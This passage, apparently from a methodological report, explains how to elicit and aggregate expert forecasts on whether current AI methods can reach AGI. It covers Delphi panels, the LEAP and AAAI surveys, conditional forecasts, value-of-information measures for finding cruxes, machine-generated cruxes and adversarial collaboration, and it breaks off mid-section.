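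Panellists also write down their reasons. A sceptic who gives outcome A 5% should name the ability that current methods lack and a result that would raise the estimate. The facilitator circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the panel discusses them to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. The panellists don't have to agree at the end. For example, one panellist might have given A 15% after counting a model that keeps updating its own parameters as a new method, although the rules allow such a model under A. If she moves to 40% after learning this, the panel's estimate has improved. If she moves because most of the others said 40%, the spread shrinks just as much but nobody has learned anything. The facilitator should therefore keep both rounds of estimates and ask panellists who changed theirs why they did.

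Finally, the researcher combines the second-round estimates by a rule fixed in advance. Suppose five panellists give outcome A 2%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 36%, the median is 20%, and the geometric mean of the odds, also commonly used, gives 27%. Research reviewed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple median does well in many settings. But medians for four outcomes may not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues use means for such questions. They also cite a finding that averaging the forecasts of well-calibrated people produces a badly calibrated forecast. When a panel splits into two camps, the combined figure may be a view that nobody holds, so the researcher should also publish the individual estimates.

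### The surveys nearest to the dispute

None of the three surveys most relevant to the dispute followed all of these steps. The one that came closest to asking about methods was conducted by AAAI, a scholarly society for AI researchers, for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 people who took part, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked mainly in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

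The 76% is the share of respondents who doubted scaling, not the probability that scaling will fail. On one of their own questions, Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Suppose AAAI's respondents used the words in the same way. Their average estimate of scaling's chance of success would be 43% if the doubters meant 35% and everyone else meant 70%, but 16% if the doubters meant 5% and everyone else meant 50%. The statement also has no deadline. Respondents could have answered "unlikely" whether they thought current methods need one modest addition or considered them a dead end.

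The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the result further in its headline, which mentions only language models although the statement covers every current approach. According to the article, the report's contributors thought the obstacles were that current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously, have no structured memory of past episodes, and are weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world.

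AAAI's respondents also chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body). If AGI was about as popular as these, the 76% figure is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people. Among those who chose reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, so they leaned towards Marcus's position on a related question. They may be right, but the result may partly reflect AAAI's long association with research on symbolic reasoning.

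Grace and colleagues surveyed a larger and more systematic sample, but they asked when machines would reach human level, not which methods would get them there. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). In a pilot, people who were offered $50 replied much more often than people who weren't, so the team offered the money to everyone. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

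The journal version appeared in October 2025, when the answers were two years old. In the team's 2022 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. That date had moved by only one year since 2016, but a little over a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. The 2023 answers are therefore a poor guide to what the same researchers think in late 2026.

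### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Researchers can track such changes by surveying the same panel repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends it five or six questions roughly every month. In the first three waves, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also asks 1,400 members of the American public and 60 *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

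LEAP panellists see background data for each question, give a probability or a range, and explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and any panellist can win prizes for accuracy or for good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panellists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the results are out, but they don't discuss them as a group, so LEAP is closer to Delphi than to IDEA.

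In the early waves, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The median forecast also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the panel rejected the timelines of AI company leaders, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the four professions.

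The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this, assuming it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation in every sector. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

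The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but the year 2047.

These years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they are easy to misquote. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate, since multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products, but 2057 is fairer than 2050 to compare with the 2047 that Grace and colleagues reported. The ten-year gap is surprising because LEAP's target is easier, with no physical work and a 90% threshold. The two teams surveyed different populations and combined the answers differently, so the gap does not show that AI researchers have become more cautious.

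In the dispute about methods, an account of what would have to change is more useful than a date. The institute asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but left their answers out of its summary of the wave's highlights.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about where AI will be in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of these people, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The question measures expected impact, so someone could have raised their answer because firms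 were adopting AI faster, without changing their mind about what current methods can do.

Later waves were about the consequences of AI. In Wave 9, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast many outcomes twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. For example, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. This format separates a person's beliefs about the technology from their beliefs about its effects. Wave 10, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about possible benefits, including longer lives.

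### Disagreement and uncertainty

Two experts who give different forecasts may each be very unsure. To measure how much of the variation comes from disagreement, Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts. Imagine picking an expert at random and then picking an outcome at random from that expert's own range of possibilities. The variance of the result has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

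Across all the questions on which panellists could express a range, disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the total uncertainty, with one making up 49% and the other 51%.

In the pooled forecasts of AI-assisted work hours for 2030, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between them accounted for the rest. These correspond to standard deviations of about 16 points within a typical expert's forecast and about 15 between experts. An expert who considers the rest of the panel as well informed as herself should be as unsure as the whole pool, with a standard deviation of 22 points. If hers is 16, she is treating her own judgement as better than her colleagues'. The share of variance due to disagreement was also larger at longer range, rising from 35% for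 2025 to 47% for 2030.

The team had to fit a curve to each expert's three answers to get these figures, but a simpler comparison is consistent with them. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts for 2030 ran from 9% to 30%, while the typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive differed from those of the typical AI researcher. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although the forecasts ranged very widely. Some respondents had probably misjudged their colleagues' views, and would have learned this in a Delphi-style second round.

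The same arithmetic can show how much of one person's uncertainty comes from the dispute about methods. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that current methods suffice. She expects AGI around 2032 if they do, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and around 2055 if they do not, with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within the two cases averages 54.5 and the variance between them is about 132, so the question of methods accounts for 71% of her uncertainty about the date. A single date cannot reveal this, but a survey could ask for the two dates separately, just as Wave 9 asked about slow and rapid progress.

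### Selection and anchoring

People with certain views may be more willing to answer a survey. LEAP's organisers listed about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 completed at least one survey, and found other participants through recommendations and a magazine's lists of influential people. About 28% of first-wave respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of the group the organisers wanted to represent. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of that group.

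Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by *raking*. They gave more weight to people from under-represented groups and less to the others, adjusting one characteristic after another until the sample roughly matched the target on all of them. Laboratory employees then made up 16% of the weighted sample, and people with ties to effective altruism 12%. The main results hardly changed, which is reassuring. But raking assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who did not. It also requires knowing the true share of each characteristic, and nobody knows what share of experts holds the scaling view.

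Even when a sample has no such bias, its forecasts depend on how the organisers define the population. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

*Anchoring* occurs when a number in the question pulls the answers towards it. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2023, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Those who first saw examples of the odds of very unlikely events gave estimates that were lower, by a factor of nearly a million, than the others did.

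LEAP's background data can have a similar effect. Before forecasting the share of work hours assisted by AI, panellists read that the current level was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a study, and a later version implied about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% is nine times the figure panellists saw, but only a little over four times the revised one. It is now impossible to know whether they would have forecast more than 18% if they had seen the revised figure.

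Some respondents also struggle with probabilities. In the 2023 survey, 196 people said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace's team removed those answers. Asking for written reasons, as LEAP does, might have exposed subtler confusions.

### Misread questions

The most serious known mistake in LEAP came from its organisers. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues misreported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

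A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average answer is then 23%, but the chance that most panellists choose it is zero. If every expert instead sees a 46% chance that just over half the panel will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will, the average answer is still about 23%. The published figure is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to about 46% for the chance that a majority chooses "rapid". Even that chance may differ from an expert's own probability of rapid progress, because the expert might think the majority will be wrong.

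Outside readers noticed the mistake in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. A commentator who writes as titotal explained the error to the institute and published an analysis of it. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Asking people to predict a panel's opinion gives the organisers something to score when nobody can measure the event itself. The AGI question in Wave 8 is a better version because it asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a genuine probability. But if the panel is unrepresentative, this now affects the question's outcome as well as the forecasts.

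Summaries can also mislead. The Wave 8 post describes its AGI target in a footnote as beating "the top human performance", a harder test than beating the 90th percentile. After Wave 5, Good Judgment, which supplies LEAP's superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post had left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment had a commercial interest in the answer, because the question was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Anyone who uses an elicited number should still check it against the exact question.

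### AI systems as forecasters

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, specialised AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. These systems make some parts of elicitation much cheaper. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of leading models forecasts catastrophic risks every week. Each model does its own web research and submits a probability with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute also asks the models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

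A researcher could ask AI systems the sample question in fifty different wordings, too many for any human panel, and measure how much the answers change. Their probabilities for the dispute itself deserve more caution. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI systems have not yet been shown to do well, and the sample question runs to 2035, much further ahead than most questions on which they have been scored. The models were also trained on much of the same text, including both camps' published arguments, so their errors are probably correlated and adding more models to the group will do little to cancel them.

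## Finding the questions on which the disagreement turns

Suppose that after two rounds of estimates, a scaling advocate gives outcome A of the sample question a 70% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. Nobody can check either estimate until a system passes or 2035 ends. The two can make progress sooner if they find a *crux* (a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question) that events will resolve within a few years.

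### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method called *double crux* for two people who disagree, which Duncan Sabien described in 2017. They first reduce their disagreement to a specific statement that one accepts and the other rejects. Each person then goes through the beliefs behind their own position and lists the cruxes, meaning the beliefs that would change their mind about the statement if they turned out to be false. The two compare lists to find a double crux, which is another statement that they disagree about and that is a crux for both. They then examine the double crux instead of the original statement. If it is too hard to settle, they look for another double crux behind that disagreement.

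Suppose the sceptic thinks that current systems can't hold a job because they fail to build on what they learned the week before. The advocate thinks they will hold whole jobs within three years, and says she would lose much of her confidence if they didn't, so this question is a good candidate for a double crux. The two could also argue about whether language models really understand anything, but that can't be a double crux because the advocate would keep her forecast even if she lost the argument.

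The method depends on people correctly predicting how they would react to news they have not received. It also treats a change of mind as all or nothing, but the advocate's confidence might fall from 70% to 40%, and they would still think current methods have a fair chance. If the two people find several candidate questions, the method does not rank them. Stating beliefs as probabilities helps with the last two problems but not the first.

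### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is a probability for one event given that another happens. Let U be the main event, here outcome A, and let C be a "yes" to a possible crux. Each person gives P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C does not happen follows from these three:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data from a 2023 project on AI risk, includes a question that fails as a crux for one participant, who used the alias Eve. She gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 15% chance that cyberattacks would cause a specified level of damage before 2030. Assuming the attacks did cause that damage, she still put the chance of extinction at 3%. The formula then gives 3% for the case without the attacks too, so the answer to the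 question would not change her estimate of extinction, however important cyberattacks may be in themselves.

Some sets of answers are impossible. A sceptic who gives U 10%, C 30% and U given C 50% implies a 15% chance that both happen, which is more than the 10% he gave U alone. Scaling advocates are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Someone who gives U 70%, C 80% and U given C 60% implies a 110% chance of U if C does not happen. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the 2023 project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) checked 647 sets of forecasts and asked people to revise the impossible ones. They still had to discard 13 sets, six because they were incoherent and seven because they implied that extinction was certain or impossible if the crux did not happen. That is only 2% of the sets, but it leaves out those that people had already corrected. In *Conditional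 Trees*, a related study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers, and that nobody knows how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

Possible answers can also be unreliable, because the formula magnifies small errors when C is very likely. If someone gives U 70%, C 95% and U given C 71.5%, the implied probability of U without C is 41.5%. If she had instead given 72.5% for U given C, a difference too small for anyone to defend, the implied probability would be 22.5%. It is safer to ask for both conditional probabilities and let her adjust the numbers until they are consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for these calculations, has one function for people who gave three probabilities and another for people who gave all four.

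The wording "if C happens" can refer to C's effects or to what C is evidence of. Suppose C is that governments restrict the largest training runs by 2029. The restriction itself would make current methods less likely to reach the target, but learning of it could make that outcome seem more likely, because it may suggest that the systems had become powerful enough to frighten governments. Rosenberg's team believes that most of its participants treated C as evidence. That is the right reading for finding cruxes, since the aim is to learn what a person would conclude from seeing C, and the question should specify it.

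### The value of information

A good crux has to be able to go either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these in the *value of information* (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to C to improve their forecast of U:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

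KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If *p* is the right probability after the news, the divergence is the improvement in a person's expected log score when they move from *q* to *p*. It is zero if the news changes nothing. VOI averages the improvement over both answers. The report's figures use logarithms to base 10. Its authors chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

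No question can be worth more to a person than learning whether U is true. That maximum value is −P(U) log P(U) − P(not U) log P(not U), which is 0.265 for someone at 70% and 0.141 for someone at 10%. Someone who is nearly certain expects to learn little from any question, so it is fairer to compare a question's value to different people as a percentage of each person's maximum.

The table shows this applied to two invented questions. The first is whether, by the end of 2029, a system built only with current methods will do ten randomly chosen remote jobs for three months each as well as a median employee. The second is whether a model will pass a new exam of professional knowledge by the end of 2028. Both people expect it to pass.

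| | Jobs: advocate | Jobs: sceptic | Exam: advocate | Exam: sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| P(C) | 75% | 15% | 95% | 90% |
| P(U) if C happens | 80% | 45% | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| P(U) if it does not | 40% | 3.8% | 41.5% | 5.5% |
| VOI | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Share of maximum | 11% | 26% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The jobs question is quite useful to both. The exam is of very little use. The advocate would lower her estimate by almost 30 points if every model failed it, but she is nearly sure that at least one will pass.

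People often propose events that would change their minds a lot but almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call these *red flags* when the event would raise a person's estimate, and note that other writers call them "cruxes". Suppose the sceptic says he would go from 10% to 80% if a system built with current methods replaced the entire office staff of a large insurer by the end of 2027, and gives that a 0.5% chance. This jump is twice as large as the one he would make after a "yes" on the jobs question, but the VOI is only about a twelfth as large. If 2027 ends without such a system, as he expects, his estimate will barely change.

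Someone who sees a 10% chance that current methods can reach transformative capability cannot coherently give more than a 12.5% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 80%, because 12.5% × 80% is already 10%. A very confident sceptic who is asked what would convince them completely will therefore name red flags, which are events they consider unlikely. It is more productive to ask what would move them from 10% to 25%. Red flags are still worth writing down in advance, in case one does happen.

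### The value of discrimination

A question can teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once C has an answer. For two probabilities *a* and *b*, Rosenberg and colleagues add the divergence of *a* from *b* to the divergence of *b* from *a*. The sum simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b)(logit a − logit b) / ln 10

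where logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is the amount the first person would gain in expected log score by adopting the second person's probability, if the second is right, plus what the second would gain in the opposite case. The value of discrimination is then

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

The weight *w* is the probability of C, on which the two people may also disagree. To find a compromise, the report converts their probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root. With this *geometric mean of the odds*, the compromise probabilities of C and of not C add up to 100%, which they generally don't with a geometric mean of the probabilities themselves.

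In the report's example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will be built and gives a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe either way. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He agrees with Alice's 60% if AGI is built but otherwise puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4%, so his overall figure is 1%. Their disagreement about catastrophe is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI were built and rise to about 1.5 if it were not. Their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, have a geometric mean of 1, so *w* is 50% and the VOD is about 0.52.

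On the jobs question, the advocate and the sceptic start with a disagreement of 0.793, which would fall to 0.241 if the answer is yes and to 0.443 if it is no. Their odds on C are 3 to 1 and 3 to 17, which gives a *w* of 42.1%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.358 and the VOD is 0.435, or 55% of their current disagreement. The change looks smaller in percentage points, with the gap falling from 60 to about 36. The exam would hardly help. Its *w* is 92.9%, and the disagreement would rise slightly to 0.811 after a pass and fall to 0.391 after a failure, so the VOD is 0.012.

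If two people give C the same probability, C cannot have a positive VOD. Each person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold if C turned out true and if it turned out false, weighted by their own P(C). When both people use the same weights, the gap between their estimates also averages out to the present gap. If a 60-point gap would shrink after one answer, it must therefore grow after the other. The same rule holds for the logarithmic measure, because the divergence is a convex function of both probabilities. The exam has a VOD near zero mostly because the two people nearly agree on how likely a model is to pass.

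To find a question that will bring the camps closer to agreement, a researcher should first look for events to which they give very different probabilities, then check that learning whether those events happened would change both camps' views. Double crux also requires the two sides to differ on the question, but more crudely, because one person has to accept the statement and the other has to reject it.

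A crux that only one side cares about can make the disagreement worse. Suppose the sceptic wants to know whether researchers who examine a model's internal workings will find a consistent representation of physical laws. He thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. His estimate on the main question would rise to 24% if they did and fall to 4% if they did not. The advocate also gives the finding a 30% chance, but she cares only about what systems can do, so her estimate stays at 70% either way. The sceptic would learn something, yet the VOD is −0.13. The 2023 project found a similar mismatch. An accepted theoretical solution to the AI alignment problem would have cut the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the other group's.

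Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much each side expects the other to learn, by combining one person's P(C) with the other's possible updates. On the jobs question, the value of the sceptic's updates is 0.036 using his own 15% chance of a "yes" but 0.135 using the advocate's 75%, so she expects him to learn more from the answer than he expects to. The report treats such differences as opportunities for a bet.

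The geometric mean works poorly when someone is nearly certain. If one person gives C 50% and another gives it 0.0001%, the compromise is 0.1%, so the second person's confidence almost entirely determines the weight C gets. Recalculating the VOD with each person's own P(C) is a useful check. The jobs question would reduce the disagreement by 0.50 using the advocate's P(C) and by 0.38 using the sceptic's. A question with a high VOD in both calculations is a good crux, and no compromise probability is needed to show this.

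### Conditional trees

These measures rank questions that somebody has already thought of. McCaslin and colleagues tested a way of generating questions. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

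An interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question and then brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and raise the interviewee's estimate a lot if it happened. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail and gave a new probability, assuming the event happened. The interviewer then asked for a second event by a later date, assuming the first had happened, and if possible a third. People who started with a very high estimate looked for events that would lower it. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and every branch ends in a probability for the ultimate question.

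In the dispute about methods, a researcher might give outcome A a 30% chance. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer to the jobs question will be "yes" by 2029, which would raise her estimate for outcome A to 50%. A "no" would lower it to about 17%. If the answer is "yes", her next question is whether the same kind of system can learn an unfamiliar profession on the job by 2032. She gives that a 50% chance, and would put outcome A at 70% if it can and 30% if it can't. The tree shows how much the second answer still matters once the first is known, which two separate cruxes would not show. If her final estimates were 52% and 48% instead, the second question would add little.

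A question-writing team turned the interviewees' events into 75 forecasting questions. For each one, they considered several wordings and looked for ways the answer could technically be yes even though the intended event had not happened. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and people familiar with the experts' views separately selected questions. In a longer survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions that remained. For four of the best questions, they also forecast all 16 combinations of answers.

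In the final comparison, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the interview questions had a higher value of information (VOI) than every popular question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the interviews. The same eight superforecasters had helped to filter the 75 questions, while the team had chosen the platform questions mainly for their popularity, so the advantage comes from the whole process, including the filter. With so few raters, one high rating could also raise a question's average, and every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. The filter was unreliable too, because a question that the team had picked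 at random from the bottom half, as a check, ranked second among the 2030 questions in the experts' ratings. The best question overall achieved only 6.3% of the maximum VOI for the superforecasters.

The interviewers found that people drifted towards dramatic, unlikely events despite the 10% rule. They suspect a higher threshold might work better, because interviewees may anchor on the number they hear. For the dispute about methods, an interviewer could ask for events with a 20% to 80% chance of happening. Sceptics would look for events that would raise their estimates, and advocates for events that would lower them. The sample should also be more balanced than McCaslin's, in which 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%.

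Anyone can now add forecasts to part of the result through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which presents the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and a pair of conditional questions for each indicator. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person borrow the structure of another's model and fill in their own probabilities. If a sceptic whose usual estimate is 10% puts his numbers into an advocate's tree and gets 10%, the two can see which branches they disagree about. If he gets 40%, either the tree leaves out something he considers important or he has not thought his 10% through.

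### Cruxes found by machine

McCaslin's method took a lot of work, and the team suggests that language models could do some of it. Researchers have tried three approaches, in which the models read what people have already said, propose their own cruxes, or write many forecasts and look for points where the forecasts differ.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), by Truong, Puranam and Koçak, analyses what leading proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers used an ensemble of language models to break the speakers' arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. They then combined each side's main arguments about existential risk, jobs and human relationships, and looked for the premises on which the sides differed. On existential risk, the sides differed mainly over causation, particularly whether a complex system's behaviour follows from its design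 or emerges unplanned. On jobs, they differed over whether theories based on past technologies still apply. The researchers found no significant disagreement about moral values on either topic. They note that the 2023 project also found differences over causes and forecasts rather than values, but needed months of meetings.

Sorting premises this way would help with the dispute about methods, because it would separate disagreements about definitions from those that evidence can settle. But the podcast analysis identifies only broad themes. One of them, "Design or emergence", has no date and no rule for deciding the answer, so nobody can assign it a VOI. The authors also acknowledge that their method captures only what people say in public, which may not be why they hold their views.

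Asking a model directly for its cruxes works badly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times and defined a crux as a question on which those forecasts disagreed and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. The events were 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts each, and 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 each. The basketball forecasts all drew on the same stock of scouting reports. The researchers tried three ways of finding cruxes: asking the model to predict them before it saw any forecast, extracting them from a single finished forecast, and comparing forecasts two at a time to record the factual questions on which they took different sides.

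To compare two lists, the team pooled them, grouped questions with the same meaning, and calculated the share of groups containing questions from both lists. They then shuffled the list labels and calculated the share again. If the model could foresee its own disagreements, the real overlap should be about as high as the shuffled one. For the basketball games it was 13%, against 39% after shuffling. For the Metaculus questions it was 40%, against 71%, although there the model predicted its cruxes from the wording of the question alone, without the news that the forecasts had used. Lists of cruxes drawn from a single forecast came much closer to the shuffled figure but still lacked many of the cruxes found by comparing several forecasts.

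For one game, the model generated a generic question before forecasting: whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts actually differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match, which anyone can look up. But Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally and did not measure the value of information (VOI), so some of the questions the model failed to predict may have been trivial. Also, most of the models that made the predictions were small.

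Nobody has shown that human experts have the same blind spot. A facilitator would still be wise to compare the panellists' written reasons in pairs, as well as asking people to name their cruxes. An advocate may say that everything depends on compute, when her reasons and the sceptic's actually differ on how often a model's mistakes go unnoticed in the workplace.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cruxes that models propose are informative. Eight models proposed one crux for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each crux had to resolve within a 30-day window. A separate model determined when each crux was answered. The study then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence again to compare the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average price in the 24 hours after. Each crux gets only one answer, so a single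 price change can't reveal its VOI, but the average over many cruxes estimates the average VOI.

More capable models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.90 between scores and independent measures of capability. But even the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that measured the price change at random times. Reber and colleagues report a top score of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for the baseline. For an event priced at 50%, these scores correspond to moves of about seven and five percentage points. Stronger models have appeared since, and good cruxes probably score too low on the test, because traders often see an answer coming and move the price before it is official.

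For the sample question, a single result is unlikely to move any market price clearly, because the outcome may be nine years away. A long list of candidate questions is easy to generate by machine, but the sceptic and the advocate have to make the conditional forecasts themselves.

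## Running an adversarial collaboration

Once a sceptic and a scaling advocate have found a question whose answer would shift both their views, they still have to agree on how to answer it and what each answer would mean. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they agree on both before they see the evidence, do the work together and publish the result jointly.

### The procedure

Psychologists developed the method for disputes in their own field. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting contradictory results on whether people try harder to reach goals they helped set. They designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke, whom both trusted, as mediator. Most of the conflict came from the instructions. Latham had given people reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply told them what the goals were. Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, became the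 method's best-known advocate, and in 2001 he published a protocol for it with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig. Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, has since adapted it to disputes about the future.

A collaboration that combines Kahneman's rules with Tetlock's has six steps.

1. Each side recruits people whom others in its camp respect, and the two sides choose a neutral arbiter.
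2. Each side states the other's case until the other accepts the statement as fair.
3. The sides design a test together. They look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat.
4. Each side writes down what it expects and how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter keeps the record, because people misremember their own predictions.
5. They run the test. The side that dislikes the result will usually think of a flaw it had not noticed before, so each side may propose one further test.
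6. They publish one paper with the conclusions they share. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length they agreed on beforehand. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other walks out.

Suppose the camps disagree about whether skill gained on tasks a computer can grade carries over to tasks it can't. They take an openly available model, train it further by reinforcement learning on only mathematics and programming, and ask experienced managers to grade business plans it wrote before and after the training, without telling them which are which. The managers rate 40% of the earlier plans as good as a professional's. The advocate had predicted that the figure would rise to at least 55%, and the sceptic that it would reach 43% at most. Both had also recorded how the result would change their estimates for outcome A of the sample question: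 a rise to 55% would take the sceptic's from 10% to 15%, and no rise would take the advocate's from 70% to 60%. Without that record, the sceptic could decide afterwards that business plans resemble programming after all, and the advocate could say that the training had been too short.

A test that is fair and important to both sides is hard to find. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, describes two common problems. If an experiment does not directly address a theory, its supporters may need extra assumptions to derive a prediction, which leaves them with little confidence in it. Looking for something that every theory makes a prediction about can also lead to tests of peripheral points. The business-plan test has the first problem for LeCun. His objection that language models do not understand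 the physical world implies nothing definite about business plans, so he could keep his view whatever the result. Predicting what happens to objects would be a better test for him, but the advocate would then need extra assumptions about how much video the model should have seen.

### What participants report

Most of what is known about how adversarial collaborations go comes from people who finished one. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 participants in 18 projects, mostly in the social sciences. They heard back from 29 scholars in 13 of the projects, including three who had been arbiters.

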